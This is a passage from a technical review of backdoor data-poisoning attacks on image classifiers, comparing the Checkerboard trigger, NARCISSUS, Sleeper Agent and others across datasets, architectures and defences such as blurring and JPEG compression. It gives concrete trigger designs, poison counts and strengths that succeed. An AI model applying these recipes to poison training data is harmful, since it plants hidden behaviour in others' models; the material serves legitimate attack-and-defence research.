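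These results complicate claims about surrogate mismatch. In *IU* (2026), a trigger generated with a pretrained convolutional network worked well on other convolutional networks but reached only 75.4% on a ViT, with 0.62% of the data poisoned. *IU* attributes the drop to differences between convolutional and ViT features. But triggers made without any model can also be weaker on transformers, so some of the drop may come from the victim. Testing a ViT-generated trigger on the same victim would help separate the two causes.

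### What each attacker needs

Dirty-label poisoning needs control over labels, which only some attackers have. Someone who contributes photographs of their own face also supplies the name, so they could add a trigger to photographs of strangers and submit them under that name. The same plan fails if the victim collects unlabelled images and pays annotators to label them, because an annotator will label a triggered truck as a truck. Clean-label poisoning still works in this case because the annotator gives the poisoned image the label the attacker wants.

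The dirty-label attacker otherwise needs only a few images from outside the target class, and adding a patch or a blend to them takes almost no computation. Wu and colleagues list only the victim's training in their estimates of what these attacks require, and in a poisoning attack someone other than the attacker does that training. The *NARCISSUS* attacker needs target-class photographs and a related public dataset, and has to train a surrogate and compute the trigger before making any poisoned images.

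### What label inspection would catch

A person who looks at a truck labelled "bird" will see the error, but first has to come across it. Suppose 25 of 50,000 training images carry wrong labels and an inspector checks a random sample. A sample of 1,000 images has about a 40% chance of including at least one poison:

1 − 0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.40.

A sample of 5,000 raises the chance of finding at least one poisoned image to 93%. With three poisons, as on PubFig, checking a tenth of the images would find at least one only 27% of the time. An inspector who found one might still take a single wrong label for an ordinary mistake unless the trigger is visible. Sorting the images by loss, as Turner and colleagues did, improves the odds of finding the poisons.

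Checking labels cannot expose clean-label poisons, but an inspector may notice the trigger pattern, and automatic filters can look for it. Abbasi and colleagues say dataset filters work against many dirty-label and patch-style poisons.

One defence that Zeng and colleagues tested sets aside the 500 training examples with the lowest loss, since networks often learn triggered images unusually quickly. With 25 clean-label poisons in the training set, it isolated none. Zeng and colleagues did not test it against 25 mislabelled images, so this result does not show that correct labels caused the failure. The number of poisons may matter more than their labels. In *BackdoorBench*, the same defence isolated no label-consistent poisons when they made up 5% of CIFAR-10, but at 10%, every image it isolated was a poison.

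### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares a mislabelled trigger made without a model to an optimised clean-label trigger on the same range of victims at equal strength. Zeng and colleagues compared the two only on ResNet-18, and at unequal strengths. Their tests on nine pairs of surrogate and victim did not include a mislabelled trigger. Feng and colleagues varied the label and the victim, but used the same optimised pattern in both versions of their attack.

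A suitable experiment would train several convolutional networks and transformers from scratch, each with the same number of poisons. The optimised and model-free triggers would have equal average pixel change, both in training and at test time, and each would be tested once with correctly labelled poisons and once with mislabelled ones. As a control, both triggers would also be tested on victims trained without poisons. If the model-free trigger weakened as much on a transformer as the optimised one, the victim would be the main cause. If only the optimised trigger weakened, surrogate mismatch would be the likelier cause.

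## 2026: a trigger calculated without a model, and conflicting re-tests

Triggers made without a model had usually needed wrong labels or hundreds of poisons. In a May 2026 preprint, Yang and colleagues proposed one that keeps the labels correct and needs only 20 poisons on CIFAR-10. They call it Checkerboard because it makes each pixel slightly brighter or darker than its neighbours. The attacker needs some target-class images to alter, but no other training data and no surrogate. Any difference in ASR between two victims must therefore come from the victims or from chance.

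The preprint also re-tests older attacks, and some of its results differ greatly from the original ones, most of all for *NARCISSUS*.

### Deriving the pattern

Yang and colleagues start with a linear classifier for distinguishing triggered images from clean ones. They chose a linear one because the first step in most image networks is linear, so a pattern that stands out at that step should be easy for the later layers to use.

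Let x be a clean image and x + αδ the same image with the trigger, where every value in δ lies between −1 and 1 and α is the strength. The classifier gives each image a score, w·x. A trigger is easy to detect if it shifts the average score by a lot compared with the natural variation in scores. The Fisher discriminant ratio measures this:

J(w) = (mean of w·(x + αδ) − mean of w·x)² / (variance of w·(x + αδ) + variance of w·x).

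Adding the same pattern to every image moves the mean by α(w·δ) and leaves the variance unchanged. With the best choice of w, the ratio becomes

(α²/2) δᵀC⁻¹δ,

where C is the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of pixel values varies together. The inverse, C⁻¹, gives the most weight to changes that are rare in natural images.

For example, suppose two neighbouring pixels each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Their sum then has a variance of 3.8, while their difference has a variance of 0.2. A trigger that brightens both pixels by 1 shifts the sum by 2, so δᵀC⁻¹δ is 2²/3.8, or about 1.05. A trigger that brightens one pixel by 1 and darkens the other by 1 shifts the difference by 2, which gives 2²/0.2, or 20. By this measure, the alternating trigger is 19 times as easy to detect, although both triggers change each pixel by the same amount.

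Calculating C for whole images would require data. Yang and colleagues instead assume that each pixel resembles the ones directly above, below and beside it. They also give the trigger the same value in the red, green and blue channels. If gᵢ is the trigger's value at pixel i, the quantity to maximise becomes

λ Σ (gᵢ − gⱼ)² + β Σ gᵢ²,

where the first sum runs over all pairs of adjacent pixels, the second runs over all pixels, and λ and β are positive constants. No squared difference can exceed 4, and no gᵢ² can exceed 1. In row u and column v, the checkerboard has the value

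g(u, v) = (−1)^(u+v).

The pattern reaches both limits everywhere because adjacent pixels always have opposite signs. Its negative is the only other pattern that does. The answer doesn't depend on λ or β, so the attacker has nothing to tune.

The calculation ignores that a pixel cannot be darker than black or brighter than white. Yang and colleagues show that the best pattern stays the same if this limit affects all pixels in the same way on average. In real photographs, where a bright sky may fill the top half, the exact best pattern could differ.

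### Cut edges and attack success

When every gᵢ is +1 or −1, a pair of adjacent pixels contributes 4λ if their signs differ and nothing if they match. A pattern's score therefore depends only on how many edges it cuts. An edge links two adjacent pixels, and it is cut when one is brightened and the other is darkened. A 4×4 grid has 24 edges, and a 32×32 CIFAR-10 image has 1,984.

Yang and colleagues tested several patterns on ResNet-18, each with 20 poisons and a strength of 10/255 in both training and testing. The target was CIFAR-10's class 0, "airplane". The stripes are one pixel wide, and the salt-and-pepper noise assigns each pixel +1 or −1 at random.

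| Pattern | Cut edges, 4×4 grid | Cut edges, 32×32 image | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | 24 | 1,984 | 95.72% |
| Vertical stripes | 12 | 992 | 84.01% |
| Horizontal stripes | 12 | 992 | 58.44% |
| Checkerboard of 2×2 blocks | 8 | 960 | 33.93% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 12 on average | 992 on average | 4.15% |

The checkerboard cuts the most edges and has the highest ASR, as the derivation suggests. The other patterns fit the derivation less well. A random pattern gives adjacent pixels opposite signs half the time, so on average it cuts as many edges as the stripes do, and every pattern in the table changes each pixel by the same amount. Yet the stripes reached ASRs of 58.44% and 84.01%, while the random pattern reached 4.15%. Yang and colleagues do not make this comparison, but their figures imply that contrast between neighbouring pixels cannot fully explain what a victim learns.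 The regularity of the pattern, or something that goes with it, must also matter.

Even the 4.15% may not come from learning the trigger, since a clean victim assigned 5.20% of images with the checkerboard to the target class. A version of the noise with values spread evenly between −1 and 1 reached 0.64%, but it was also a weaker trigger, with an average squared change one third as large.

The 4×4 grid exaggerates the difference between the blocks and the stripes. The blocks cut a third fewer edges than the stripes on that grid, but on a full CIFAR-10 image the difference is only 3%, which is too small to account for a gap of 25 to 50 percentage points.

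The checkerboard's lead in the calculation also depends on leaving out diagonal neighbours, which always match in a checkerboard. On the 4×4 grid, stripes cut all 18 diagonal edges and 12 of the ordinary ones. Stripes would score higher than the checkerboard if a diagonal edge counted for more than two-thirds of an ordinary one, and on a large image the threshold is about half. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their derivation does not guarantee the highest ASR, so they ran the comparison.

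They tested their assumption about neighbouring pixels more directly by calculating C from all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They then searched numerically for the best pattern with the same value in all three colour channels, and found an irregular checkerboard with an ASR of 93.48%. This is good evidence that the simple assumption captures most of what matters about the images.

When the search could choose a separate value for each of the three colours, the ASR was only 10.23%. This search can choose any pattern the restricted one can, so its best solution must have at least as high a Fisher ratio. The search does not always find the best solution, but the result still suggests that a high ratio is not enough to make a trigger easy to learn. Yang and colleagues take the result as support for using one value across the colours.

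### Results on four datasets

The clean and poisoned victims in the next table are ResNet-18 models trained from scratch. CelebA-8 is a set of celebrity photographs in eight classes, one for each combination of three attributes: heavy makeup, an open mouth and a smile. IN-100 is a set of 100 ImageNet classes.

| Dataset | Poisons | Training strength | Clean victim | Poisoned victim | Poisoned victim, trigger 1.5 times as strong |
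|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 10/255 | 5.20% | 95.72% | 99.76% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 10/255 | 0.07% | 96.39% | 99.48% |
| CelebA-8 | 20 | 10/255 | 0.01% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| IN-100 | 520 | 16/255 | 0.01% | 83.76% | 98.14% |

The response before poisoning is small in every row, so poisoning accounts for nearly all of the ASR. On CIFAR-10, the trigger pushes even the clean victim slightly towards the airplane class. If the clean victim's ordinary mistakes were spread evenly, it would classify about 0.65% of the images in each other class as airplanes, and the response to the trigger is higher than that.

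The abstract gives an ASR of 99.99% for 20 poisons and a training strength of 10/255. In the detailed results, the attack reaches that rate on ResNet-18 when the test images carry the trigger at 20/255. Without this magnification at test time, the ASR is 95.72%.

A single poisoned image gave an ASR of 74.41% on CIFAR-10. On IN-100 the attack needed hundreds, and the ASR rose sharply with the number of poisons, from 59.23% with 460 to 83.76% with 520. With 520 poisons, reducing the training strength from 16/255 to 12/255 cut the ASR to 50.34%.

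Yang and colleagues suggest that the textures in larger photographs hide the trigger, while the smooth skin and backgrounds in portraits make it stand out. They also propose choosing target-class photographs with simple backgrounds, but these results come from randomly chosen ones. The larger photographs and the smaller number of images per class could also contribute to the difference.

The choice of target class made little difference. Across all ten CIFAR-10 classes, the ASR ranged from 90.35% to 96.78%, with 94.56% for birds. Across ten IN-100 target classes, it ranged from 79.25% to 87.63%.

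Making the poisons took less than a tenth of a second on each dataset. On the same graphics card, the attacks that train a surrogate or optimise each poison generally took about 17 minutes to 28 hours (1,000 to 100,000 seconds).

### Results by victim

Yang and colleagues trained six architectures from scratch on CIFAR-10, again with a trigger strength of 10/255 in both training and testing. DenseNet-121 is a convolutional network in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier layers. CCT and ViT-Small are transformers.

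| Victim | Clean accuracy, 20 poisons | ASR, 20 poisons | ASR, 100 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 95.53% | 98.83% | – |
| ResNet-18 | 94.55% | 95.72% | – |
| VGG16 | 93.06% | 92.13% | – |
| MobileNetV3 | 92.67% | 89.09% | – |
| CCT | 88.35% | 50.23% | 76.06% |
| ViT-Small | 83.81% | 35.77% | 53.58% |

The ASR differs by 63 points between DenseNet-121 and ViT-Small, with no surrogate to blame.

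The models rank in the same order by ASR as by clean accuracy. Yang and colleagues suggest that transformers need more data than CIFAR-10 provides, so they learn both the classes and the trigger less well. The four convolutional networks also follow this order, which fits the idea, but their accuracies span less than three points. The large differences in ASR and accuracy are between convolutional networks and transformers, so the table doesn't show whether the ASR differences come from accuracy or architecture.

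With 20 poisons and twice the training strength, the trigger reached 89.26% on CCT and 79.63% on ViT-Small. The transformers had evidently learned to respond to the pattern, but less strongly than the other networks.

The difference between families nearly disappeared when Yang and colleagues took three victim networks pretrained on all of ImageNet and fine-tuned all their weights on IN-100, with 520 poisons at 16/255.

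| Fine-tuned victim | Type | ASR at 16/255 | ASR at 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-S | Convolutional | 84.51% | 97.68% |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 82.13% | 96.93% |
| Swin-T | Transformer | 79.21% | 91.56% |

Not all transformers therefore share the weakness of the CIFAR-10 transformers. Pretraining may explain the change, but so may the larger images or the higher poison budget, which was 40% of the target class on IN-100 and at most 2% on CIFAR-10. The networks had also seen the 100 classes during pretraining, so the test does not cover a victim who fine-tunes on classes the network has not seen.

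### Filters that remove the trigger

A pattern that alternates at every pixel is easy to blur away. Averaging over a 3×3 square of the checkerboard leaves only a ninth of the trigger's strength, because five of the nine pixels have one sign and four have the other. A 5×5 square has 13 pixels of one sign and 12 of the other, which leaves 1/25.

With 20 CIFAR-10 poisons, the ASR was 65.07% after 3×3 averaging and 1.18% after 5×5 averaging, but the larger filter also cut clean accuracy to 88.41%. Gaussian blur, which gives nearby pixels more weight, preserved more clean accuracy. At a width of one pixel, it left less than 1% of the trigger's strength and cut the ASR to 0.67%, with clean accuracy at 93.08%. At half a pixel, it left about a third of the trigger's strength and did not reduce the ASR.

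On IN-100, the stronger blurs reduced the ASR to between 9% and 13%, while JPEG compression at a quality setting of 85 reduced it to 0.16%. The same compression reduced the ASR to 0.64% on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy with compression was 69.53% on IN-100 and 92.41% on CIFAR-10. Many image collections already store photographs as JPEGs, and compressing them again at this setting would stop the default attack with a small loss of clean accuracy. These filters work because the trigger changes from one pixel to the next, so the results do not apply to triggers that vary more slowly across the image.

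The defence that looks for unusually low training losses failed, leaving an ASR of 97.63%. The poisoned images had losses similar to those of clean images, or even higher.

### Older attacks in the same tests

Yang and colleagues ran nine earlier clean-label attacks with the same number of poisons as Checkerboard. On CIFAR-10, the label-consistent attack, the sine-wave stripes, Invisible Poison, *NARCISSUS* and Sleeper Agent all had success rates below 1%, and Huynh and colleagues' trigger generator reached 6.08%. The most successful earlier attack, at 34.99%, was the attribute trigger of Zhu and colleagues, which visibly changes the subject of a photograph and does not limit how much each pixel can change.

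The competing attacks used surrogates with the same architecture as the victim, so the comparison does not test how well they transfer across architectures, and a difference in architecture cannot explain why they failed.

The shared pixel bound of 10/255 restricted some attacks more than others, and it removed most of Invisible Poison's trigger. In a separate test with 500 poisons, Yang and colleagues ran each competing attack with its published settings, and Invisible Poison reached 73.1%. Huynh and colleagues' generator, whose original tests used five times as many poisons, reached 92.18%.

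### Conflicting results for *NARCISSUS*

*NARCISSUS* improved much less. The next table compares the original CIFAR-10 result with the later ones. All victim models are ResNet-18s, and "as published" means the experimenters reported using the original attack or its published settings.

| Source | Training images | Target class | Poisons | Trigger strength, training / test | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
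| Zeng and colleagues | 50,000 | Bird | 25 | 16/255, 48/255 | 97.36% |
| *Wicked Oddities* | 50,000 | Airplane | 25 | As published | 56.16% |
| Yang and colleagues | 50,000 | Airplane | 20 | 10/255, 10/255 | 0.53% |
| Yang and colleagues | 50,000 | Airplane | 20 | 10/255, 15/255 | 0.97% |
| Yang and colleagues | 50,000 | Airplane | 500 | As published | 50.1% |
| *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* | 1,000 | Airplane | 20 | 8/255, 16/255 | 6.93% |

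Trigger strength is the largest known difference between the experiments that produced 97.36% and 0.53%. In the linear model, poisoning with a trigger of strength a changes the weights in proportion to a, so a test trigger of strength b changes the score in proportion to a × b. This product is 16 × 48 = 768 for Zeng and colleagues and 10 × 10 = 100 for Yang and colleagues. Suppose the stronger combination raises the chance that the victim gives the target answer from 0.5% to 97%. The weaker combination would have 100/768 of that effect on the log-odds, which would raise the chance only to between 1% and 2%. By this estimate, trigger strength alone could account for nearly all of the difference in results.

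However, the estimate does not fit another result from Zeng and colleagues, who measured an ASR of 30.6% with a training bound of 2/255. Even if the test trigger had a strength of 48/255, the product would be only 96, so the linear model would again predict less than 2%. A deep network may learn faint triggers better than the linear model suggests. Alternatively, the magnified pattern may produce part of the 30.6% by itself, as it would in a clean victim. That effect would shrink or vanish in tests without magnification, which would also help explain the 0.53%.

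The attack succeeded 50.1% of the time, about half its rate in the original test, despite using its published settings and 20 times as many poisons. Attack strength therefore does not explain the drop. The results do not list the test-time strength used for each compared attack, so the trigger may not have been magnified, but even then 500 poisons should have made up for much of the loss. In the same test, the sine-wave stripes, which need no surrogate, reached 92.5%.

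Differences in the surrogate's training are unlikely to fully explain the lower ASRs in the later results either. When Zeng and colleagues varied that training, the lowest ASR they found was 70.63%, well above those results.

The target class is a more likely cause, because every later test in the table uses airplanes and the original uses birds. The original surrogate had already been trained on images of geese and penguins, but perhaps on nothing that similar to an airplane. Checkerboard worked about equally well on both targets, but unlike the *NARCISSUS* trigger, its pattern does not depend on the target. Repeating one of the later tests with "bird" as the target would show how much of the gap the target class explains.

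The victims' training also differed: Yang and colleagues trained theirs for 100 epochs with a starting learning rate of 0.1, while *Wicked Oddities* used 300 epochs and a starting rate of 0.01. The choice of poisoned images may also add variation, but chance would rarely produce a selection extreme enough to explain the gap, and both papers averaged several runs.

The original attack did better on Tiny-ImageNet. *Wicked Oddities* measured a success rate of 90.40% with randomly chosen images, slightly above the 85.81% that Zeng and colleagues reported. The rate was 1.88% with images that a pretrained network ranked as easy and 95.78% with those it ranked as hard. So a second team reproduced the attack's high success rate, though not on the dataset with the best-known result.

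The result on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images provides little evidence either way. A network trained on so few images makes many mistakes, and some of those mistakes assign images to the target class. The other five clean-label attacks in that test scored between 8% and 11%, so a rate of 6.93% may occur without any backdoor.

Face photographs give a more informative comparison. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* reports an ASR of 73.20% for *NARCISSUS* on eight classes of celebrity photographs, with 20 poisons and trigger strengths of 8/255 in training and 16/255 at test time. The surrogate was trained on 100 ImageNet classes rather than on other faces. Yang and colleagues also used 20 poisons on an eight-class task from the same collection, with a slightly stronger trigger in training, and measured an ASR of 8.29% at 10/255 and 9.04% at 15/255.

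The test strengths of 15/255 and 16/255 are too close to explain the difference. But the 20 poisons made up a fifth of the target class in the test that reached 73.20%, and only 0.04% in the other, which used 46,088 target-class photographs. The larger set gave the victim many more clean examples to learn the class from without the trigger. The images also differed in size, so the poisoned share may not be the only cause. Still, Checkerboard reached 100% on the larger set with the same number of poisons, which is strong evidence that it needs a smaller share of the class to be poisoned.

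On IN-100, Yang and colleagues tested *NARCISSUS* with the original paper's training bound of 16/255 and poisoned 40% of the target class. The ASR was 10.25% when the test trigger had the same strength as in training, and 19.23% when it was 1.5 times as strong (24/255). On CIFAR-100, the same increase raised the ASR from 11.42% to 25.48%. The original paper's threefold magnification would probably have raised both rates further.

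None of these re-tests varies the architecture of the *NARCISSUS* surrogate while keeping the victim fixed, so they neither confirm nor contradict the nine-pair transfer table in the original paper. They do weaken the assumption that the attack starts with a success rate near 100% on any target. The three later papers each proposed their own method, which gave their researchers less reason to tune a rival, although *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* reports careful tuning of every baseline.

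### Re-tests of Sleeper Agent

The results for Sleeper Agent are easier to reconcile. All the rates below are source-specific and come from ResNet-18 victims trained on CIFAR-10.

| Source | Poisons | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 20 | 0.70% |
| Zeng and colleagues | 25 | 6.00% |
| Souri and colleagues (original) | 50 | 24.71% |
| Souri and colleagues (original) | 500 | 85.27% |
| Yang and colleagues | 500 | 61.3% |
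| Li and colleagues | 5,000 | 70.60% |

With 50 or fewer poisons, the rates rise steadily with the budget, even though three different teams measured them. The 0.70% result also used a tighter bound of 10/255, which weakens the attack.

With 500 poisons, the original tests averaged a rate of 85.27% over many pairs of classes, while Yang and colleagues got 61.3% on one pair, with automobiles as the source and airplanes as the target. These results are compatible, because some pairs in the original tests did much worse than the average.

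With 20 poisons on CelebA-8, Yang and colleagues report a 36.10% success rate for Sleeper Agent, far above its rates on the other datasets. This figure needs particular caution because the source and target classes differ only in whether the person is smiling. Both contain people with a closed mouth and no heavy makeup. The clean victim's accuracy was about 79%, so it probably confuses these two classes often without any trigger. Measuring the success rate of Sleeper Agent's patch on a clean victim would show how much of the 36.10% is ordinary confusion.

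### Re-tests of the hand-made triggers

The label-consistent attack reached 23.12% with 500 poisons and its published settings, compared with 2.78% when Souri and colleagues tested it with the patch faded to 16/255. The patch's visibility could explain most of this difference, since Turner and colleagues found that a faint trigger needs several times as many poisons.

A small patch with correct labels worked better in *Wicked Oddities* than earlier work would suggest. On ResNet-18, poisoning randomly chosen airplanes gave an ASR of 30.81% with 250 poisons, 45.01% with 500 and 78.28% with 1,000. Turner and colleagues had needed more than 1,250 poisons to pass 50% for most target classes. But they were testing the original *BadNets* trigger, while *Wicked Oddities* used the small checkerboard from the label-consistent attack. Airplanes may also be an easy target for a patch.

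The sine-wave stripes provide the cleanest comparison between laboratories, because they come from a formula and need no surrogate. With 500 randomly chosen airplane images and a ResNet-18 victim, Yang and colleagues measured an ASR of 92.5%, while *Wicked Oddities* measured 60.54%. Yang and colleagues may have used stronger stripes at test time, as Barni and colleagues did in some of the original tests, and the two teams trained their victims differently. Such experimental choices can evidently change an ASR by about 30 points, as much as many of the transfer gaps that researchers attribute to a mismatched surrogate.

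## Why optimised triggers carry over to other architectures

An optimised trigger can work on an unseen victim model for two reasons. The victim may already respond to the pattern because it learned some of the same features from clean data as the surrogate did. It may also learn the pattern from the poisoned training samples, in which case the surrogate matters much less. Most transfer tests report a single attack success rate (ASR), which doesn't separate the two effects.

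### Two parts of a trigger's effect

The linear classifier from earlier sections separates them. Let w be the weights the victim would have after training on clean data, and d the change that the poisons make to those weights. A trigger t then adds

(w + d)·t = w·t + d·t

to the score of the target class. The term w·t is the response before poisoning, and d·t is the learned response.

Suppose again that the trigger follows the signs of the surrogate's weights, with every pixel change at the bound ε. If the victim has n weights, all of size m, and a share a of them have the same sign as the surrogate's, the response before poisoning is

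w·t = εnm(2a − 1).

With 3,072 weights of size 0.01 and a bound of 16/255, εnm is 1.93. The last two columns below give a clean victim's confidence that a truck with the trigger is a bird, assuming that confidence is 2% without the trigger.

| Sign agreement | w·t at 16/255 | w·t at 48/255 | Confidence at 16/255 | Confidence at 48/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (chance) | 0 | 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 60% | 0.39 | 1.16 | 3% | 6% |
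| 90% | 1.54 | 4.63 | 9% | 68% |
| 100% | 1.93 | 5.78 | 12% | 87% |

The learned response does not depend on the victim's weights matching the surrogate's in sign, because each training step on a poison adds a positive amount, η(1 − p)‖t‖², to it. In the earlier example, 25 poisons that the victim already classified with 98% confidence added about 0.06 per step, so about 25 such steps would add as much as 90% sign agreement does.

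Tripling the trigger at test time triples both parts, so it cannot be used to tell which is larger. The parts also add up in the score but not in the ASR. If the poisons add 1.5 to the score of the magnified trigger, they raise the confidence from 2% to 8% on a victim with no sign agreement beyond chance. On a victim with 90% agreement, the same amount of learning raises the confidence from 68% to 90%, which is nearly four times the increase.

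### Features that models share

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found that a universal perturbation computed on one network often fools other architectures too. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offered an explanation. They altered photographs slightly so that a trained network assigned each one to a wrong class, relabelled them with that class, and trained a new network only on these images. The new network classified ordinary test photographs far better than chance. These slight changes must therefore carry information that predicts the classes, and training on similar data would tend to make other networks use it too. In the linear model, this would mean sign agreement above 50%.

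In *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how several kinds of trigger affect clean networks and how well each works as a backdoor. They poisoned 500 CIFAR-10 airplane images, 10% of the class, and applied each trigger at the same strength in training and testing. They used a VGG9, a small relative of VGG16, to generate the universal and per-image perturbations. They used a two-layer network to generate the shortcut pattern, which is meant to make triggered images easy to tell from clean ones. The random noise was generated without a model and was the same for every image.

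| Trigger | Separation loss | Clean ResNet-18 loss | Clean VGG16 loss | ASR, ResNet-18 | ASR, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, 16/255 | 0.014 | 2.40 | 2.72 | 12% | 16% |
| Universal perturbation, 16/255 | 0.002 | 2.92 | 3.19 | 51% | 63% |
| Per-image perturbations, 16/255 | 1.27 | 8.92 | 9.77 | 22% | 44% |
| Shortcut, 16/255 | 0.0001 | 1.19 | 1.21 | 30% | 33% |
| Random noise, 32/255 | 0.0001 | 6.28 | 6.31 | 99% | 98% |
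| Universal perturbation, 32/255 | 0.0001 | 15.45 | 17.92 | 92% | 93% |
| Per-image perturbations, 32/255 | 0.35 | 16.38 | 18.63 | 80% | 84% |
| Shortcut, 32/255 | 0.00001 | 4.22 | 4.02 | 93% | 91% |

The separation loss measures how well a two-layer network can tell triggered images from clean ones. Guessing would give 1.39. The next two columns give a clean network's average loss on triggered images with their correct labels. Guessing evenly among the ten classes would give 2.30. Yu and colleagues include triggered airplanes when they calculate the ASR, so a trigger with no effect would score about 10%.

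The per-image perturbations partly support the shared-feature explanation. They were made on a VGG9 but clearly carried over to a clean ResNet-18, raising its loss to 8.92. As a backdoor trigger, however, they reached only 22% on ResNet-18, not far above the 10% floor. A high loss means that the network no longer gives the correct label, but not necessarily that it predicts "airplane".

The universal perturbation, by contrast, disturbed the clean ResNet-18 only slightly more than random noise did, but its ASR was 39 points higher. Most of that advantage probably came from what the victim learned. The losses do not prove this, because the clean network may have classified many of the images as airplanes, and Yu and colleagues do not report how often it did.

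The shared-feature explanation also predicts that a trigger from a VGG9 should work better on a VGG16 than on a ResNet-18. At 16/255, the ASR was higher on VGG16 by 12 points for the universal perturbation and 22 for the per-image ones, compared with 3 or 4 points for the noise and the shortcut. But the ASR was also 17 points higher on VGG16 (76% against 59%) when Yu and colleagues used no surrogate and blacked out the same 200 pixels in every poisoned image, so VGG16 may just be easier to poison with some patterns.

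Adversarial training is another possible test, since a network trained on altered inputs should rely less on faint features. Yu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 victims this way and tested eight clean-label attacks. The success rates of all eight fell to between 10% and 15%, about what would be expected if the triggers had no effect. However, one of the attacks uses a trigger that imitates a faint reflection of another picture, so the drop is not specific to triggers built on predictive features.

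### Patterns that victims learn easily

If victims readily learn any distinctive pattern that always appears with one label, a trigger could transfer without matching any feature the victim would learn from clean data. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that a trigger is just another feature of the training data, and that it can't be distinguished from a natural feature without further assumptions about the data. A network that learns whatever predicts the label would then learn both.

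Random noise at 32/255 provides the clearest support. Its signs are unrelated to any network's weights, yet it reached 99% on ResNet-18 and 98% on VGG16, more than the universal perturbation at the same strength. Blacking out 300 pixels gave 94% and 92%. It is somewhat unclear how much of this the victim models learned, because noise this strong also raised the clean ResNet-18's loss to 6.28, and Yu and colleagues used only airplanes as the target in this test.

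At half the strength, however, the noise barely worked. Yang and colleagues also found that random patterns failed with 20 poisons, while a checkerboard of equal strength succeeded. The linear model cannot explain this difference, because it predicts about the same learned response to any two patterns with the same squared norm. Victims therefore learn some repeated patterns more easily than others, and a surrogate is one way to find an easily learned pattern when the trigger has to be faint.

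A trigger can be easy to separate from clean images and still have a low ASR. At 16/255, the shortcut had the lowest separation loss of the four triggers, but its ASR was only 30%. It also disturbed the clean network least. A victim model can still recognise an airplane that carries the shortcut, so the natural features explain the label and 1 − p is small.

A backdoor can survive retraining on clean images without resembling anything the network learned from them. Clean networks barely respond to Yang and colleagues' checkerboard trigger, yet when they retrained a victim on clean data, with a method that penalises neurons with unusually large weights, the ASR fell only from 95.72% to 94.81%. Zeng and colleagues removed inactive neurons from a poisoned network and retrained it on clean images, and the ASR, initially 97.10%, never fell below 90.8%. They take this as a sign that their trigger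 shares features with the target class, and suggest that it activates the same neurons as real target-class images, but the checkerboard result shows that a trigger can persist without doing so.

### A difficulty for inward-pointing triggers

Zeng and colleagues attribute the transfer of the *NARCISSUS* trigger to its direction, which points toward the inside of the target class. That could explain why a model responds to the trigger before any poisoning, but it makes the response learned from poisoned data harder to explain. An inward-pointing trigger raises the model's confidence in the correct label, which weakens the learning signal.

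Suppose a partly trained victim gives a bird photograph a 90% chance of being a bird. An inward trigger that adds 1.93 to the bird score raises this to 98.4%, so 1 − p falls from 0.10 to 0.016. An outward trigger that subtracts 1.93 lowers the chance to 57%, so 1 − p rises to 0.43. The victim therefore learns about 27 times as much about the trigger from a training step on the outward poison. At test time, however, the outward trigger starts from −1.93 instead of +1.93, so it has to gain 3.86 more from the poisons to match the inward trigger.

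This is less of a problem for a victim trained from scratch, because 1 − p is large for every image early in training, which gives the victim some time to learn the inward trigger. *Wicked Oddities* found that the *NARCISSUS* trigger worked far better on hard images than on easy ones, which is consistent with this explanation. 1 − p stays large for longer on hard images, which would offset the trigger's own effect on confidence.

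Yu and colleagues built a trigger that mainly pushes images away from their correct class, and compared it with *NARCISSUS*. They used 500 poisoned images, a VGG9 surrogate and a limit of 16/255 at both stages. *NARCISSUS* reached 50% on ResNet-18 and 60% on VGG16, while Yu and colleagues' trigger reached 93% and 91%. The learning-signal argument predicts this result, but the attacks also differ in other ways. Yu and colleagues' trigger changes from image to image, and their surrogate was trained on every class.

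The comparison may also help explain why re-tests of *NARCISSUS* conflict. Yang and colleagues report 50.1% for it with 500 poisons and its published settings. In the same test, they report 23.12% for the label-consistent attack, 73.1% for Invisible Poison and 61.3% for Sleeper Agent. Yu and colleagues list 23%, 73% and 61% for these three attacks under the 16/255 limit. Independent experiments are unlikely to match so closely, so the figures may have a common origin. If they do, the 50.1% comes from a trigger that was not magnified. Yu and colleagues list 92% for *NARCISSUS* under its own settings, again with airplanes as the target, so the missing magnification would explain most of the shortfall.

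### Gradients that match on another network

When the attacker picks a hidden trigger patch by hand, the poisoned images work only if training on them moves the victim's weights in nearly the same direction as training on mislabelled, patched images would. Shared features and easily learned patterns cannot explain why such a trigger carries over, because the patch does not affect clean networks and does not appear in the poisoned images.

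The attacker can align features or gradients on the surrogate, but not on the victim. In a classifier that is linear in the pixels, the features are the pixels, which are the same for every model, so poisons made for one such classifier would align equally well on any other. The loss in transfer must therefore come from the features that each deep network learns.

Sleeper Agent and *Data Taggants* worked less well when the surrogate's architecture or augmentation differed from the victim's, which is consistent with this explanation but only indirect evidence for it. Geiping and colleagues tracked gradient alignment on a ResNet-18. Measuring it on unseen victim models would show whether it predicts the attack success rate.

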